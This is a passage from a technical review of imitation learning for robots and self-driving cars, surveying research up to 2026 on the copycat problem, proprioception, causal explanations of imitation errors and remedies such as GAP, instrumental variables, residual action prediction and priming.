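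*Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) also gives extra weight to some frames, according to the gap between where the operator commanded the robot to go and where it went. Its tasks include inserting cables and mating connectors. As in the keyframe method, these weights are fixed before training and do not change the policy's inputs.

### When a robot relies on its own position

Shortcuts other than copying can also fail when the expert changes action. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, studied policies that receive camera images and proprioception, a robot's readings of its own state. In this study, the readings were the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such readings help.

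Lu and colleagues compared policies with and without proprioception on eight simulated tasks. Adding proprioception lowered the success rate on all eight. In the assembly task, which requires the robot to pick up a part and fit it onto a base, success fell from 82.6 to 74.6 per cent.

To find out when the combined policy failed, they ran the vision-only policy on the assembly task and replaced its actions with the combined policy's for ten steps. Both policies received the same observations. The swap did little harm while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it clearly lowered success when the robot had to locate the base or fit the part onto it.

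The swap alone does not prove that the combined policy ignored its camera at those moments. Any weaker policy might do the most harm when locating the base and fitting the part, because these steps leave less room for error than moving forward. But the same swap did much less damage after Lu and colleagues changed how they trained the combined policy, so ten steps of another policy's actions are not harmful in themselves, even at the delicate moments.

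### How proprioception can suppress vision

Lu and colleagues trace the problem to how the network learns. Separate networks process the images and the proprioceptive readings, and a final network combines their outputs into an action. When the gripper closes, only a few image pixels change, while one proprioceptive reading changes clearly. The combined policy can therefore reduce its loss faster by using proprioception.

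This leaves less for the visual network to learn from. With a squared-error loss, the size of each update to the visual network is proportional to the remaining error in the predicted action. If proprioception has already reduced that error by nine tenths, the update is only a tenth as large, other things being equal. The visual network may then never learn to locate objects accurately, even though their positions vary between trials and proprioception contains no information about them.

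Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP) slows the proprioceptive network's learning around changes in the robot's motion. It first divides each demonstration into stretches of consistent motion. To do this, it measures how well each small movement in every possible stretch agrees in direction with the stretch's overall movement, including rotation and the opening or closing of the gripper. It then searches for the boundaries that give the best total agreement.

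Motion usually changes gradually, so a recurrent network converts these boundaries into a probability ρ that each step belongs to a transition. The proprioceptive network's parameters ω then follow the rule

ω ← ω − λ(1 − ρ)η∇L

where η is the ordinary learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and λ is a fixed setting. The higher the value of ρ, the smaller the update. The visual network learns at its normal rate. Lu and colleagues use λ = 0.3 but describe lower values as adjusting the gradient too little, whereas in the printed rule a lower λ reduces the update more. The exact strength of the adjustment is therefore unclear.

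The published procedure also averages ρ over each batch of 128 examples before applying the rule. If the batches are random samples, their averages will be similar, and GAP may work largely by slowing proprioceptive learning throughout. Transitions found by the algorithm gave better results than transitions marked by people (96 against 83 per cent in assembly), but different markings can also change the average ρ, so this comparison does not show that the timing of the adjustment matters.

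### Results of the gradient adjustment

The table shows success rates in per cent. Random masking hides the proprioceptive input in some training examples, much as ChauffeurNet hid the car's past positions.

| Task | Vision only | Combined | Combined, random masking | Combined, GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 82.6 | 74.6 | 89.2 | 94.2 |
| Pushing an object behind a wall | 63.2 | 54.4 | 79.2 | 73.6 |
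| Inserting a pin into a hole | 43.6 | 33.2 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| Average of eight tasks | 72.6 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 80.7 |

GAP beat both the vision-only and the ordinary combined policy on every task, so proprioception was useful once it no longer held back the visual network. Masking did better on the wall task, where the target is hidden from the camera but always in the same place. On six real-robot tasks, the vision-only policy succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, the combined policy in 52 and the GAP policy in 99.

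Lu and colleagues also tested the visual network by freezing it after training and training a new final network to choose actions from its output alone. In assembly, the resulting policy succeeded in 61 per cent of trials when the visual network came from ordinary combined training and 74 per cent when it came from GAP. With objects in positions outside the training data, the figures were 45 and 69 per cent. These results support the claim that ordinary combined training had weakened the policy's vision.

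GAP has to stop early enough for the policy to learn to use proprioception as well. Lu and colleagues applied it for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. Extending it to 90 passes reduced the success rate in assembly from 94 to 72 per cent, which was lower than the ordinary combined policy's rate.

### Copying an action and following a position

Suppose every demonstration begins with the arm in the same place and the cup usually stands about 30 centimetres away. A copycat that is reaching forward keeps reaching and misses the moment to close the gripper. A policy that relies on the arm's position does change action, but it closes the gripper after about 30 centimetres, where the expert usually did, even if the cup is somewhere else.

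This second error does not depend on history, so a single-frame policy can make it too. Keyframe weights might do less to prevent it. They penalise a policy that cannot predict the change from earlier actions, but the arm's position may predict the change well throughout the demonstrations.

Lu and colleagues' experiments do not fully separate the two shortcuts. Their policies also received past observations, and a series of gripper positions shows how the gripper has been moving. Some of the measured harm could therefore come from ordinary copying.

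In both cases, an easily learned signal predicts most of the expert's actions but fails when the right action depends on something only the camera can show. With GAP, the training loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower, so relying on the easy signal was not the best fit to the recordings. The same was true of copying in CARLA without the speed reading.

### Whether to remove proprioception

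One response is to leave proprioception out altogether. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that this raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent at new horizontal positions. The robots had two wide-angle wrist cameras to provide a full view of the task, and the policy chose movements relative to the gripper's current position.

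*ReViP* (2026) studies robots that carry on as if they had completed a step when the camera shows that they failed. It attributes this to relying too heavily on the robot's own state, but warns that simply removing the state input does not fix the problem and can make performance worse.

Proprioception does not always harm performance. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the robot's current state to one large pretrained model in five different ways. The average success rate on 45 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 54.6 per cent to between 55.7 and 57.7 per cent, depending on the method. Only the largest gain was statistically significant.

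A short history of states helped more. On 20 longer tasks, Zhao and colleagues gave the model's action-generating part either the last eight states or eight copies of the current one. Success was 39.0 per cent with the real history and 30.8 per cent with the copies, so the benefit came from information about the past and not from the larger input. Much longer histories reduced success, especially on tasks that required precise control of knobs and switches.

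Pretraining alone cannot explain why these results differ from those of Lu and colleagues, who also adapted a pretrained model, Octo. Adding proprioception lowered Octo's success rate at taking an assembled part off its base from 95 to 82 per cent, but with GAP, Octo succeeded in every trial.

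## Causal and statistical explanations, 2021–2026

De Haan and colleagues explained copying as a causal error, in which the imitator mistakes something that only accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argued instead, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, that copying is a form of distribution shift, made severe because the imitator's actions affect its later inputs. Other researchers later described cases in which the error is causal, because the recordings leave out something that influenced the expert. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether more demonstrations will help.

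### Feedback without a hidden cause

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In Spencer and colleagues' diagram, arrows run from the previous situation and the previous action to the present situation, and from the present situation to the present action. If the policy receives the previous action as an input, another arrow runs directly from that action to the present one. An imitator's mistake therefore becomes part of its next input, which can lead it to repeat the mistake.

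De Haan and colleagues had called the previous situation and action confounders. A confounder influences two other variables and so makes them correlate, even if neither affects the other. Spencer and colleagues replied that the imitators in those experiments observed every variable that influenced the expert. In that case, the expert acts the same way whether a situation arises by itself, P(a | s), or someone places them in it, P(a | do(s)). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call questions about the first distribution "seeing" and questions about the second "doing". When the two distributions match, behavioural cloning will recover the expert's rule from unlimited recordings that cover every situation, as long as the network can represent that rule.

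Spencer and colleagues attribute the copycat problem to limited data, a network that cannot represent the expert's rule, or both. An imitator with either limitation must make some errors. If it relies on the previous action, it makes them in situations that are rare in the recordings, and its own behaviour then makes those situations common.

### Three regimes

How much this matters depends on whether the imitator can match the expert exactly and whether the demonstrations include the situations it will reach. Spencer and colleagues measure this coverage with a density ratio, how often the imitator is in a given situation divided by how often the expert is. C is the largest value of this ratio.

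| Regime | Can the imitator match the expert exactly? | Do the demonstrations cover its situations? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not essential, since it stays on the expert's path | more demonstrations and a flexible enough network |
| Goldilocks | no | yes (C is finite) | demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | an expert who answers questions during training |

In the middle regime, an imitator that errs with probability ε per step on the recordings makes at most TCε errors over T steps, or T²ε if that is smaller. The traffic-light recording falls in this regime if the imitator sometimes misreads the light. A green light with the brake on makes up 1 of the expert's 100 steps and 40 of the copycat's, so C is 40. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 40 errors, exactly the number the copycat makes. The older bound, T²ε, is 100 errors.

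ALICE, Spencer and colleagues' remedy for this regime, needs no further help from the expert. The imitator acts in a simulator, the engineer estimates the density ratio for each recorded situation, and the next round of training weights each recorded step by its ratio. In the traffic-light example, step 61 gets a weight of 40, the red-light steps keep a weight of 1, and the steps after 61 get 0 because the copycat never reaches them. The copycat's weighted error rises from 0.01 to 0.40, which is its error rate when it drives alone. Keyframe weights also emphasise step 61, but they are computed from the expert's actions and stay fixed, whereas ALICE's weights change with the imitator's behaviour.

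If the estimated ratios are accurate, the number of errors grows in proportion to T. But ALICE cannot give weight to situations missing from the recordings. A second version compares the states that follow the imitator's actions with those that follow the expert's. It does not require C to be finite, but it assumes that the imitator can return to the expert's path in one step from any state.

Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks, using 25 expert runs per task. It scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 in HalfCheetah against 4,487. The main shortfall was in Ant, at 3,353 against 4,186, though results there varied widely. They repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. They concluded that these tasks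 belong to the easy regime and cannot show whether a remedy works.

These results support their explanation of de Haan and colleagues' findings, but not necessarily of Wen and colleagues', because the imitators in the standard tasks received the full state, whereas Wen and colleagues had removed velocities and forces. Training can also fail to find a perfect rule that exists, as happened with the finely sampled curves in *FAST*. Spencer and colleagues count such optimisation failures among the reasons a problem can leave the easy regime.

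### An action that counts as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) described an error that can persist even with unlimited data when the expert knows something that the recordings omit. In their diagram, this hidden fact, θ, directly affects both the expert's action and the observation that follows, and the action also directly affects that observation. When the imitator acts, θ does not directly affect the action, because the imitator does not know θ.

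Ortega and colleagues' simplest example of what they call self-delusion has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability is one half.

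An invented driving example shows how self-delusion becomes copying. The road beyond a bend is either blocked or clear, with equal probability. The expert hears about blockages by radio and brakes at each step with probability 0.9 if the road is blocked and 0.1 if it is clear. The camera gives a weak hint at each step. It reads "clear" with probability 0.7 on a clear road and 0.3 on a blocked one. A model trained on the expert's recordings updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

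P(blocked | brake, reads clear) ∝ P(blocked) × P(brake | blocked) × P(reads clear | blocked)

Computing the same product for a clear road gives the second value to compare. This comparison is correct for the expert's own drive, because the expert's braking is evidence of a blockage.

Now the model drives on a clear road without a radio. It brakes by chance at each of the first three steps, and the camera reads "clear" each time. If the model treats its braking as though the expert had done it, each step multiplies the odds of a blockage by 9 for the braking and by 3/7 for the camera, or by about 3.9 in all. If it treats its braking as an intervention, Bayes' rule has no factor for the action, so each step multiplies the odds by only 3/7.

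| Steps of braking | Belief in a blockage, braking as evidence | Belief in a blockage, braking as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
| 2 | 94% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 7% |

At the fourth step, the first model brakes with probability 0.89 and the second with 0.16. The first model's probability of a blockage has risen after each sign that the road is clear.

This happens because the expert's actions are stronger evidence than the camera readings. If the expert were less consistent, braking with probability 0.6 on a blocked road and 0.4 on a clear one, each braking step would multiply the odds of a blockage by only 1.5. The camera readings would outweigh the braking, and the belief in a blockage would fall. A consistent expert therefore makes this kind of copying more likely, as in the changepoint inequality, though for a different reason.

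Ortega and colleagues give a similar example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. They ran each of the two kinds of model three times, for 20 rounds per run. The models that treated their actions as evidence settled on the best machine in one run and mostly repeated a wrong one in the other two. The models that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines, and in the last five rounds of each run they chose the best one 14 times out of 15.

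### Why recordings may not be enough

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching to train a network to treat its actions as interventions. The network predicts what the expert would do, then draws an action from that prediction and carries it out. An expert who knows a fact hidden from the network reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the network gives that action. The network's own action goes into its memory for the next step, so it learns how much evidence its past actions provide about the hidden fact.

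The procedure resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger was designed to address distribution shift, and its advantage shrinks as the imitator predicts the expert better. When a fact is hidden from the imitator, the bias remains no matter how flexible the network is or how much it has learned from recordings.

Recordings cannot replace the expert here, because once the network chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Switching to another recording that begins with the chosen action does not help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that one. Ortega and colleagues stress that this holds even if the data contain every possible sequence. Someone has to supply assumptions about what is hidden, and how to build them into training was an open problem in 2021.

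The copycat problem disappears when the observations include the hidden information. If the camera showed the road past the bend, the model's own braking would add no information about the road.

### When an imitator can discover the context

Many hidden facts become clear gradually, as when a driver learns how slippery a road is by driving on it. Swamy and colleagues studied this case in their paper on unobserved contexts. In their diagram, a context that stays fixed for a whole episode directly influences every situation and every expert action. It affects the imitator's actions only through the situations the imitator has already observed. Offline training in effect assumes a third arrangement, in which the expert took every earlier action and has just handed control to the imitator.

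A further experiment compared the two ways of updating beliefs on a noisier version of the slot-machine task, again with five choices. It varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. After 2,000 steps, the learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that treated them as evidence matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. Where it failed, it repeated its first choice forever, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes. It succeeded across a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes.

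Both learners used exact formulas for their beliefs, so this comparison shows the consequences of each way of reasoning but doesn't establish what a trained network will do. A network trained on recordings might approximate the faulty formula, ignore the history, or learn something else.

Swamy and colleagues' main theorem is more general. It concerns the average reward per step that the imitator loses relative to the expert in a very long episode.

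| Training | Limit on the long-run average loss |
|---|---|
| Expert labels the imitator's own situations, as in DAgger | final error × H |
| Imitator practises until its behaviour matches the demonstrations | final error |
| Recordings only | sum of the errors at every step |

H is the most reward the expert would lose in recovering from any single mistake. The imitator's history must eventually reveal enough about the context for it to judge actions almost as well as if it knew the context. To match the expert's average reward, the imitator must also be able to learn a policy whose error falls to zero as the episode goes on. With interactive training, it can then match that average despite early mistakes, because they make up a shrinking share of a long episode. In the bound for training on recordings, early mistakes add up and do not average out.

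A second theorem shows that this weaker limit can be the best available. In its example, an imitator follows a path along a cliff, steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and earns nothing afterwards. The error at each step shrinks towards zero, but the imitator has only a 1 per cent chance of still being on the path after 99 steps. The example involves no hidden context or copying. It proves more generally that small errors on recordings guarantee little when mistakes are permanent.

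In their robot experiments, Swamy and colleagues drew a new target speed for each episode. The expert received the target. In HalfCheetah, the imitator received only a signal of whether its speed was above or below the target, and in Ant it received the target after 200 steps. Offline imitators trained on 25 runs of up to 1,000 steps. DAgger began with the same runs and added 180 labelled runs in HalfCheetah and 225 in Ant. The history policies received the last five states and last four actions.

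Adding a history lowered the offline imitators' reward in both tasks but caused no such sharp drop with DAgger. After enough steps, DAgger with a history predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without one. This fits the theory, but DAgger had more labels as well as labels for situations it had reached itself, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

Swamy and colleagues go further and say that interaction with the environment is necessary to prevent copying. They doubt that offline remedies such as those of Wen and colleagues would carry over from simulation to real problems. In their own slot-machine results, however, the offline learner matched the expert in part of the range. Interaction is necessary for a guarantee that covers every such problem, but an offline remedy may still work on a particular one.

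### Gusts that last more than one step

In the cases so far, the expert knew at least as much as the imitator. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, considered a disturbance that neither the expert nor the imitator takes into account. Suppose a pilot demonstrates how to fly a drone along a straight line in gusty wind, and each gust affects two consecutive recorded actions. The first action moves the drone, so the gust also influences the position from which the pilot chooses the second. That position and the second recorded action therefore share a cause that is not in the data.

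Their model of the recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

where π_E(sₜ) is what the pilot intends at position sₜ and each u is a gust. The bias is easy to calculate in an invented case. Let s be the drone's distance from the line, let each action change it by aₜ, and let the pilot aim to remove 40 per cent of the distance at every step, so that π_E(s) = −0.4s. The gusts are independent and have variance σ².

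After a long flight, the variance of the distance settles at 5σ², and the covariance between the distance and the previous gust is σ². Cloning fits the slope that best predicts the recorded action from the distance, which is −0.4 + σ²/(5σ²), or −0.2. The imitator corrects only half as strongly as the pilot intended, because in the recordings the gust that pushed the drone left was usually still pushing it left. More recordings would only make the estimate of −0.2 more precise. In the same wind, the imitator's mean squared distance from the line would be twice the pilot's.

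A single-frame policy also has this bias, so the bias is not copying in the strict sense. But a history makes a closely related kind of copying possible. If past actions show that the drone recently moved further left than the pilot would have chosen, a history policy can predict that the next recorded action will also lean left. When the policy flies the drone, it adds this lean to the push already coming from the wind.

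### Past states as instruments

Swamy and colleagues removed the bias with instrumental variables, a technique from economics. An instrument is a variable that affects the input, is unrelated to the hidden disturbance, and affects the output only through the input. In the drone example, the previous position sₜ₋₁ qualifies because it helps determine the present position and the drone reached it before either of the gusts in the present action occurred.

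The correct slope is the covariance of the present action with the previous position, divided by the covariance of the present position with the previous position. In the example, this is −1.6σ² / 4σ² = −0.4, the slope of the pilot's true rule.

Swamy and colleagues developed two versions for neural networks. DoubIL first clones the pilot, including the effect of the gusts on the recorded actions. It then uses a simulator to generate a new current position from each previous position, and trains a second policy on the simulated positions and recorded actions. The simulated positions contain fresh gusts, which are unrelated to those in the recorded actions. But each simulated position differs from the one the pilot responded to. In the drone example, a plain regression on one simulated position per step would give a slope of about −0.26, and only averaging over many simulated positions per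 step would give −0.4. The paper's general derivation includes this averaging, but the printed algorithm does not.

ResiduIL does not need a simulator. It trains a second network to predict the difference between the recorded action and the policy's action from the previous state alone. The gusts that affect the recorded actions are unrelated to that state, so if the second network can predict any of the difference, the policy has learned the wrong rule. Training adjusts the policy until the second network can no longer predict the difference.

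They tested both methods on a lunar lander, HalfCheetah and Ant, after adding noise to the expert's actions. Each disturbance lasted two steps. Both methods came closer to the expert's intended actions than behavioural cloning did, and in HalfCheetah and Ant they nearly matched the expert's performance with enough data. The noise in these tests had exactly the form the methods assume.

If gusts last longer, the instrument has to come from further back, where it is less correlated with the present position. In the drone example, the correlation between the present position and an earlier one is 0.8 one step back but only about 0.1 five steps back. An estimate from such a weak instrument needs far more data. The bound on lost reward still grows with T², because instruments correct the imitator's rule only in situations the expert visited.

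### Hidden knowledge and noise together

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) combined the two problems in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. Their example is an airline that sets ticket prices. The staff know about seasons and events that the data omit, while fluctuating operating costs alter the final price without the staff's knowledge. In their diagram, both hidden variables affect the recorded action and the next situation, but the expert responds only to the seasons and events.

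A history policy can estimate the season from past prices and demand, but an ordinary one also learns to predict the fluctuations in cost. Shao and colleagues assume that the fluctuations add to the action and that those k steps apart are independent. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument. Their method, DML-IL, trains one model to continue that older history up to the present and then trains the policy on the generated continuations.

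With 40 expert runs of 500 steps, DML-IL did better than the other offline methods tested on ticket pricing and on three simulated robots with a changing target speed. Plain cloning did about as badly as a random policy in ticket pricing, with or without a history, and failed to learn a useful policy for the robots. ResiduIL did better than plain cloning but could not follow the season, because it used no history to choose its actions. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and in ticket pricing it had almost disappeared at k = 20.

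Shao and colleagues present the copycat problem as a special case of their framework, but say the practical problems differ because the misleading variables in Wen and colleagues' work are visible in the observations. Shao and colleagues' method does not resolve Ortega and colleagues' objection. It estimates the season from the history as though the expert had set all the earlier prices, but in deployment the imitator has set them itself. This does no harm if the situations alone reveal the season, but otherwise the imitator can still treat its own prices as evidence of the season.

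### Noisy measurements and new surroundings

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) covers the case where the imitator has only a noisy measurement of the hidden variable, and the measurement error may change after training. For example, a doctor's decision might depend on the patient's present vital signs and an earlier blood lactate level, but the data contain only a noisy reading of the lactate. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the true lactate level to the reading, the doctor's next action and the patient's later condition. A cloned policy that uses the reading learns to weight it according to its reliability in the original hospital, so more records from that hospital will not prepare the policy for another hospital's equipment.

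Bo and Ghassami aim for a different policy, one that chooses the action the expert would take most often if someone set the vital signs to their present values and the lactate level varied as it does among all patients. They show how to estimate this policy using the noisy reading and the earlier vital signs as indirect evidence of the true lactate level. In a test with real intensive-care records but simulated treatment decisions, the policy's error stayed stable when the measurement noise changed, while the error of behavioural cloning with the noisy reading as an input rose sharply.

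This policy is stable, but it ignores what it could learn about the individual patient. It would be a poor substitute for a history policy in driving, where the right response to a bend depends on whether the road is icy. Bo and Ghassami accept that cloning with the measurements is often sensible when nothing changes between training and use.

### Choosing inputs from the diagram

If engineers know the causal diagram, they can work out before training which inputs are safe to use. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a graphical test for whether an imitator can match an expert who observes different variables over a series of decisions. It also gives an algorithm that finds the inputs to use at each step. De Haan and colleagues attempted something similar, but they did not assume a known diagram, so they had to search for the right inputs.

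*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) made the test practical for long tasks by applying it to a short sliding window of recent steps. In one task, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the imitator has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The compass correlates with the expert's turns but influences nothing, so the test excludes it. Imitators that used the compass learned associations that no longer held when the wind changed, and they almost never reached the goal.

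Excluding the compass was not enough on longer routes. Cloning with the correct inputs achieved 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps, 71.2 per cent in one that takes about 700, and 30.8 per cent in a humanoid robot maze that takes more than 1,000. The robot drifted off the expert's path and could not get back. The humanoid is also harder to control, so length does not explain the whole decline.

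Tagor and colleagues then used the same inputs with methods that let the imitator practise in the environment. One of them, Causal SQIL, gives a reward of 1 for each recorded expert step and 0 for each of the imitator's own, so the imitator learns to return to situations the expert visited. This method and a related one reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. In these tasks, correcting the misleading input did not correct distribution shift, which was a separate fault.

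### Whether more demonstrations would help

| Explanation | What is missing from the recordings | Effect of unlimited demonstrations on cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Spencer and colleagues) | rare situations | removes the fault if training can find the expert's exact rule |
| Own actions as evidence (Ortega and colleagues) | what the expert knew | removes it only if observations outweigh actions as evidence |
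| Persistent noise (Swamy and colleagues) | a disturbance | leaves the bias in place |
| Measurement error (Bo and Ghassami) | the true value behind a reading | leaves the bias in place |

De Haan and colleagues' experiments fit the first row best. The imitator's input included everything that influenced the expert, and in some of their tasks the imitator that saw the previous action caught up as the number of demonstrations grew. The car at the traffic light belongs there too, since the light is visible and the driver's actions contain no noise.

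The stalled cars that Codevilla and colleagues reported may be a case of the second. Their expert had access to the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the imitator had one camera, so some of the expert's stops must have had causes the camera did not show. From those stops, the imitator would learn to associate standing still with an obstacle. It could then stop on an empty road and stay there because its speed was low. This would explain why more recordings did not stop the stalling, but so would the repetitiveness of the extra recordings, which Codevilla and colleagues blamed. They did not test whether hidden obstacles were responsible.

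The explanations agree more about interaction than about data. An expert who labels the situations the imitator encounters supplies the rare cases, shows what to do given the information hidden from the imitator, and reports the intended action without the noise that disturbed the recorded one. Practice in a simulator is enough for Spencer and colleagues' middle regime and for Swamy and colleagues' hidden contexts, but an imitator cannot learn from it alone which part of a noisy recording the expert intended. Neither kind of interaction prepares an imitator for a new hospital's equipment unless the interaction takes place in that hospital or in a faithful simulation of it.

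These statements describe what enough interaction can achieve. In dense CARLA traffic, keyframe weights helped the history policy far more than DAgger's expert labels did.

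## Removing or limiting information about past actions, 2022–2026

The 2020 adversary removed information about the previous action from a policy's input, but it did not help policies that used camera images. Three later methods limit the influence of past actions without an adversary, and they also need only recordings. A 2026 study of drones tried simpler measures, such as hiding the last command. All of these approaches must address the objection that a policy sometimes needs information about what it just did.

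### Predicting the change in action

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues split the policy into two streams. The memory stream receives the current image and the six before it. It learns to predict the residual, which is the difference between the expert's current and previous actions:

rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The policy stream receives the current image and a list of numbers mₜ from an inner layer of the memory stream. It learns to predict the action itself, and only its output drives the car.

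On the 100-step traffic-light recording, the residual is 1 at step 61 and 0 at every other step. Knowing the previous action reduces the error of the best guess at the action from 0.24 to 0.01, but reduces the error for the residual only from 0.0099 to 0.0098. To do better, the memory stream has to detect something that explains the change, such as the light turning green between two images.

Chuang and colleagues derive the residual from a more general aim. They want the memory to be as informative as possible about the current action to someone who already knows the previous one. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is hard to compute, but they prove a lower bound for it:

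I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the residual. The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by making the residual easier to predict from the memory. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises storing the previous action in the memory stream, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that some information about that action may remain.

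The policy stream is still trained with the ordinary loss, which favours copying the previous action. If gradients from that loss reached the memory stream, training might put the previous action back into the memory. A stop-gradient blocks them while still letting the policy stream use the memory stream's output.

Predicting the residual removes the reward for repeating an action, but a memory stream can still extrapolate from past actions. If a leg swings steadily, for example, the stream could predict every residual from the last two actions without using the scene. Chuang and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of earlier actions by having the memory stream also predict the change since two or more steps ago. This made little difference in dense traffic, where the car completed 52.0 per cent of episodes with one such prediction, 52.6 with two and 50.7 with four.

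### A first guess from the current image

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, gave the policy its full history and added a hint. A first network g receives only the current image and predicts the expert's action. The main network f receives this guess, ζₜ, along with all seven images, and predicts the action again:

ζₜ = g(oₜ), âₜ = f(oₜ₋₆, …, oₜ, ζₜ)

The paper calls this priming. Both networks train together on the expert's actions, and a stop-gradient keeps the main network's errors from changing the first network.

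The main network could still learn to copy the previous action. Wen and colleagues argue that training tends to find simple functions of the input first, and that passing on a roughly correct guess is simpler than working out that action from seven images. The network can then use the history to correct the guess.

They illustrate this with two curves, 1.5x⁵ + 2x and 1.5x⁴ + 2x, which are close together for x between 0 and 1 but far apart between 1 and 2. They trained a small network on 1,000 noisy points from the first curve, all with x between 0 and 1, and tested it between 1 and 2. When the network also received x⁵ as an input, its error relative to the first curve was 0.24. When it received x⁴ instead, it followed the second curve, with an error of 0.26, although its training data came from the first. A hint such as this extra input can therefore determine which of two equally good fits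 a network learns, even if that fit is the wrong one.

Wen and colleagues also prove a result of this kind, but only for an idealised two-layer network at a particular point in training. They trained their driving networks until the loss stopped improving, so the proof does not explain why those networks did not learn to copy later in training.

### Results in dense traffic

Both papers used NoCrash's dense traffic in the training town and withheld the car's speed. They report the same figures for the older methods, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows how 100 episodes ended, averaged over three trained networks.

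| Policy | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| History | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| History, adversary | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| History, dropout of past frames | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
| History, keyframe weights | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| Average of single-frame and history outputs | 41.7 | 43.7 | 15.0 |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
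| Priming | 49.3 | 39.4 | 12.0 |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

The older methods score higher here than in the 2021 tests, probably in part because the policies now output a single acceleration value instead of separate throttle and brake values.

Priming and residual prediction completed similar numbers of episodes but failed in different ways. Priming cut timeouts by two thirds, but collisions rose from 30.2 to 39.4. Some increase is expected because a car that never restarts is unlikely to hit anything. Residual prediction had the fewest collisions but about twice as many timeouts as priming. Averaging the outputs of a single-frame policy and a history policy did about as well as keyframe weights.

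Both papers also tested directly for copying. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to accelerate, then replaced every past image with a copy of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. In one paper, the history policy switched to stopping in 40.9 per cent of cases, compared with 23.0 per cent with keyframe weights and 16.2 per cent with residual prediction. In the priming paper, the rate was 66.4 per cent for the history policy and 27.9 per cent with priming. The history policy's results differ too much between the papers to compare the remedies across them. Within each paper, however, the test gives stronger evidence of copying than a low predictability ratio does, because it changes only the apparent past.

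Residual prediction also made the cars respond more to traffic lights. They crossed junctions on green 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for the history policy and 42.1 per cent with keyframe weights.

Chuang and colleagues raised the average reward on simulated robots with camera images from 614 to 800 in Walker2d and from 615 to 914 in HalfCheetah. Reward in Hopper rose from 740 to 894, slightly below the 951 achieved with keyframe weights. Wen and colleagues tested priming on robots that received their joint velocities with added noise. Reward rose from 628 to 1,124 in Hopper and from 639 to 1,448 in HalfCheetah, although DAgger did better in both. It rose from 2,922 to 4,798 in Ant, but a single-frame policy already earned 4,198, so most of that gain came from undoing the harm caused by the history.

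### Which parts of the two methods helped

The memory stream could not drive by itself. Chuang and colleagues tried adding its predicted residual to the previous action and, separately, training a controller on its internal features. Both versions failed every episode.

Another experiment changed what the memory stream learned to predict. The full policy completed 41.3 per cent of episodes when the target was the current action, 47.0 per cent when it was the previous action, and 52.0 per cent when it was the residual, while the plain history policy completed 34.1 per cent. It is surprising that the previous action did so much better than the plain history policy, because that memory stream was trained specifically to extract the information the method is meant to remove. Its results varied by 5.1 points between runs, so its disadvantage against the residual is not large.

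Much of the improvement may therefore come from how the streams are arranged. Success fell to 45.0 per cent without the stop-gradient, and to 23.7 per cent when both streams received the full history and were trained in the ordinary way. The second result also shows that the larger network did not cause the improvement.

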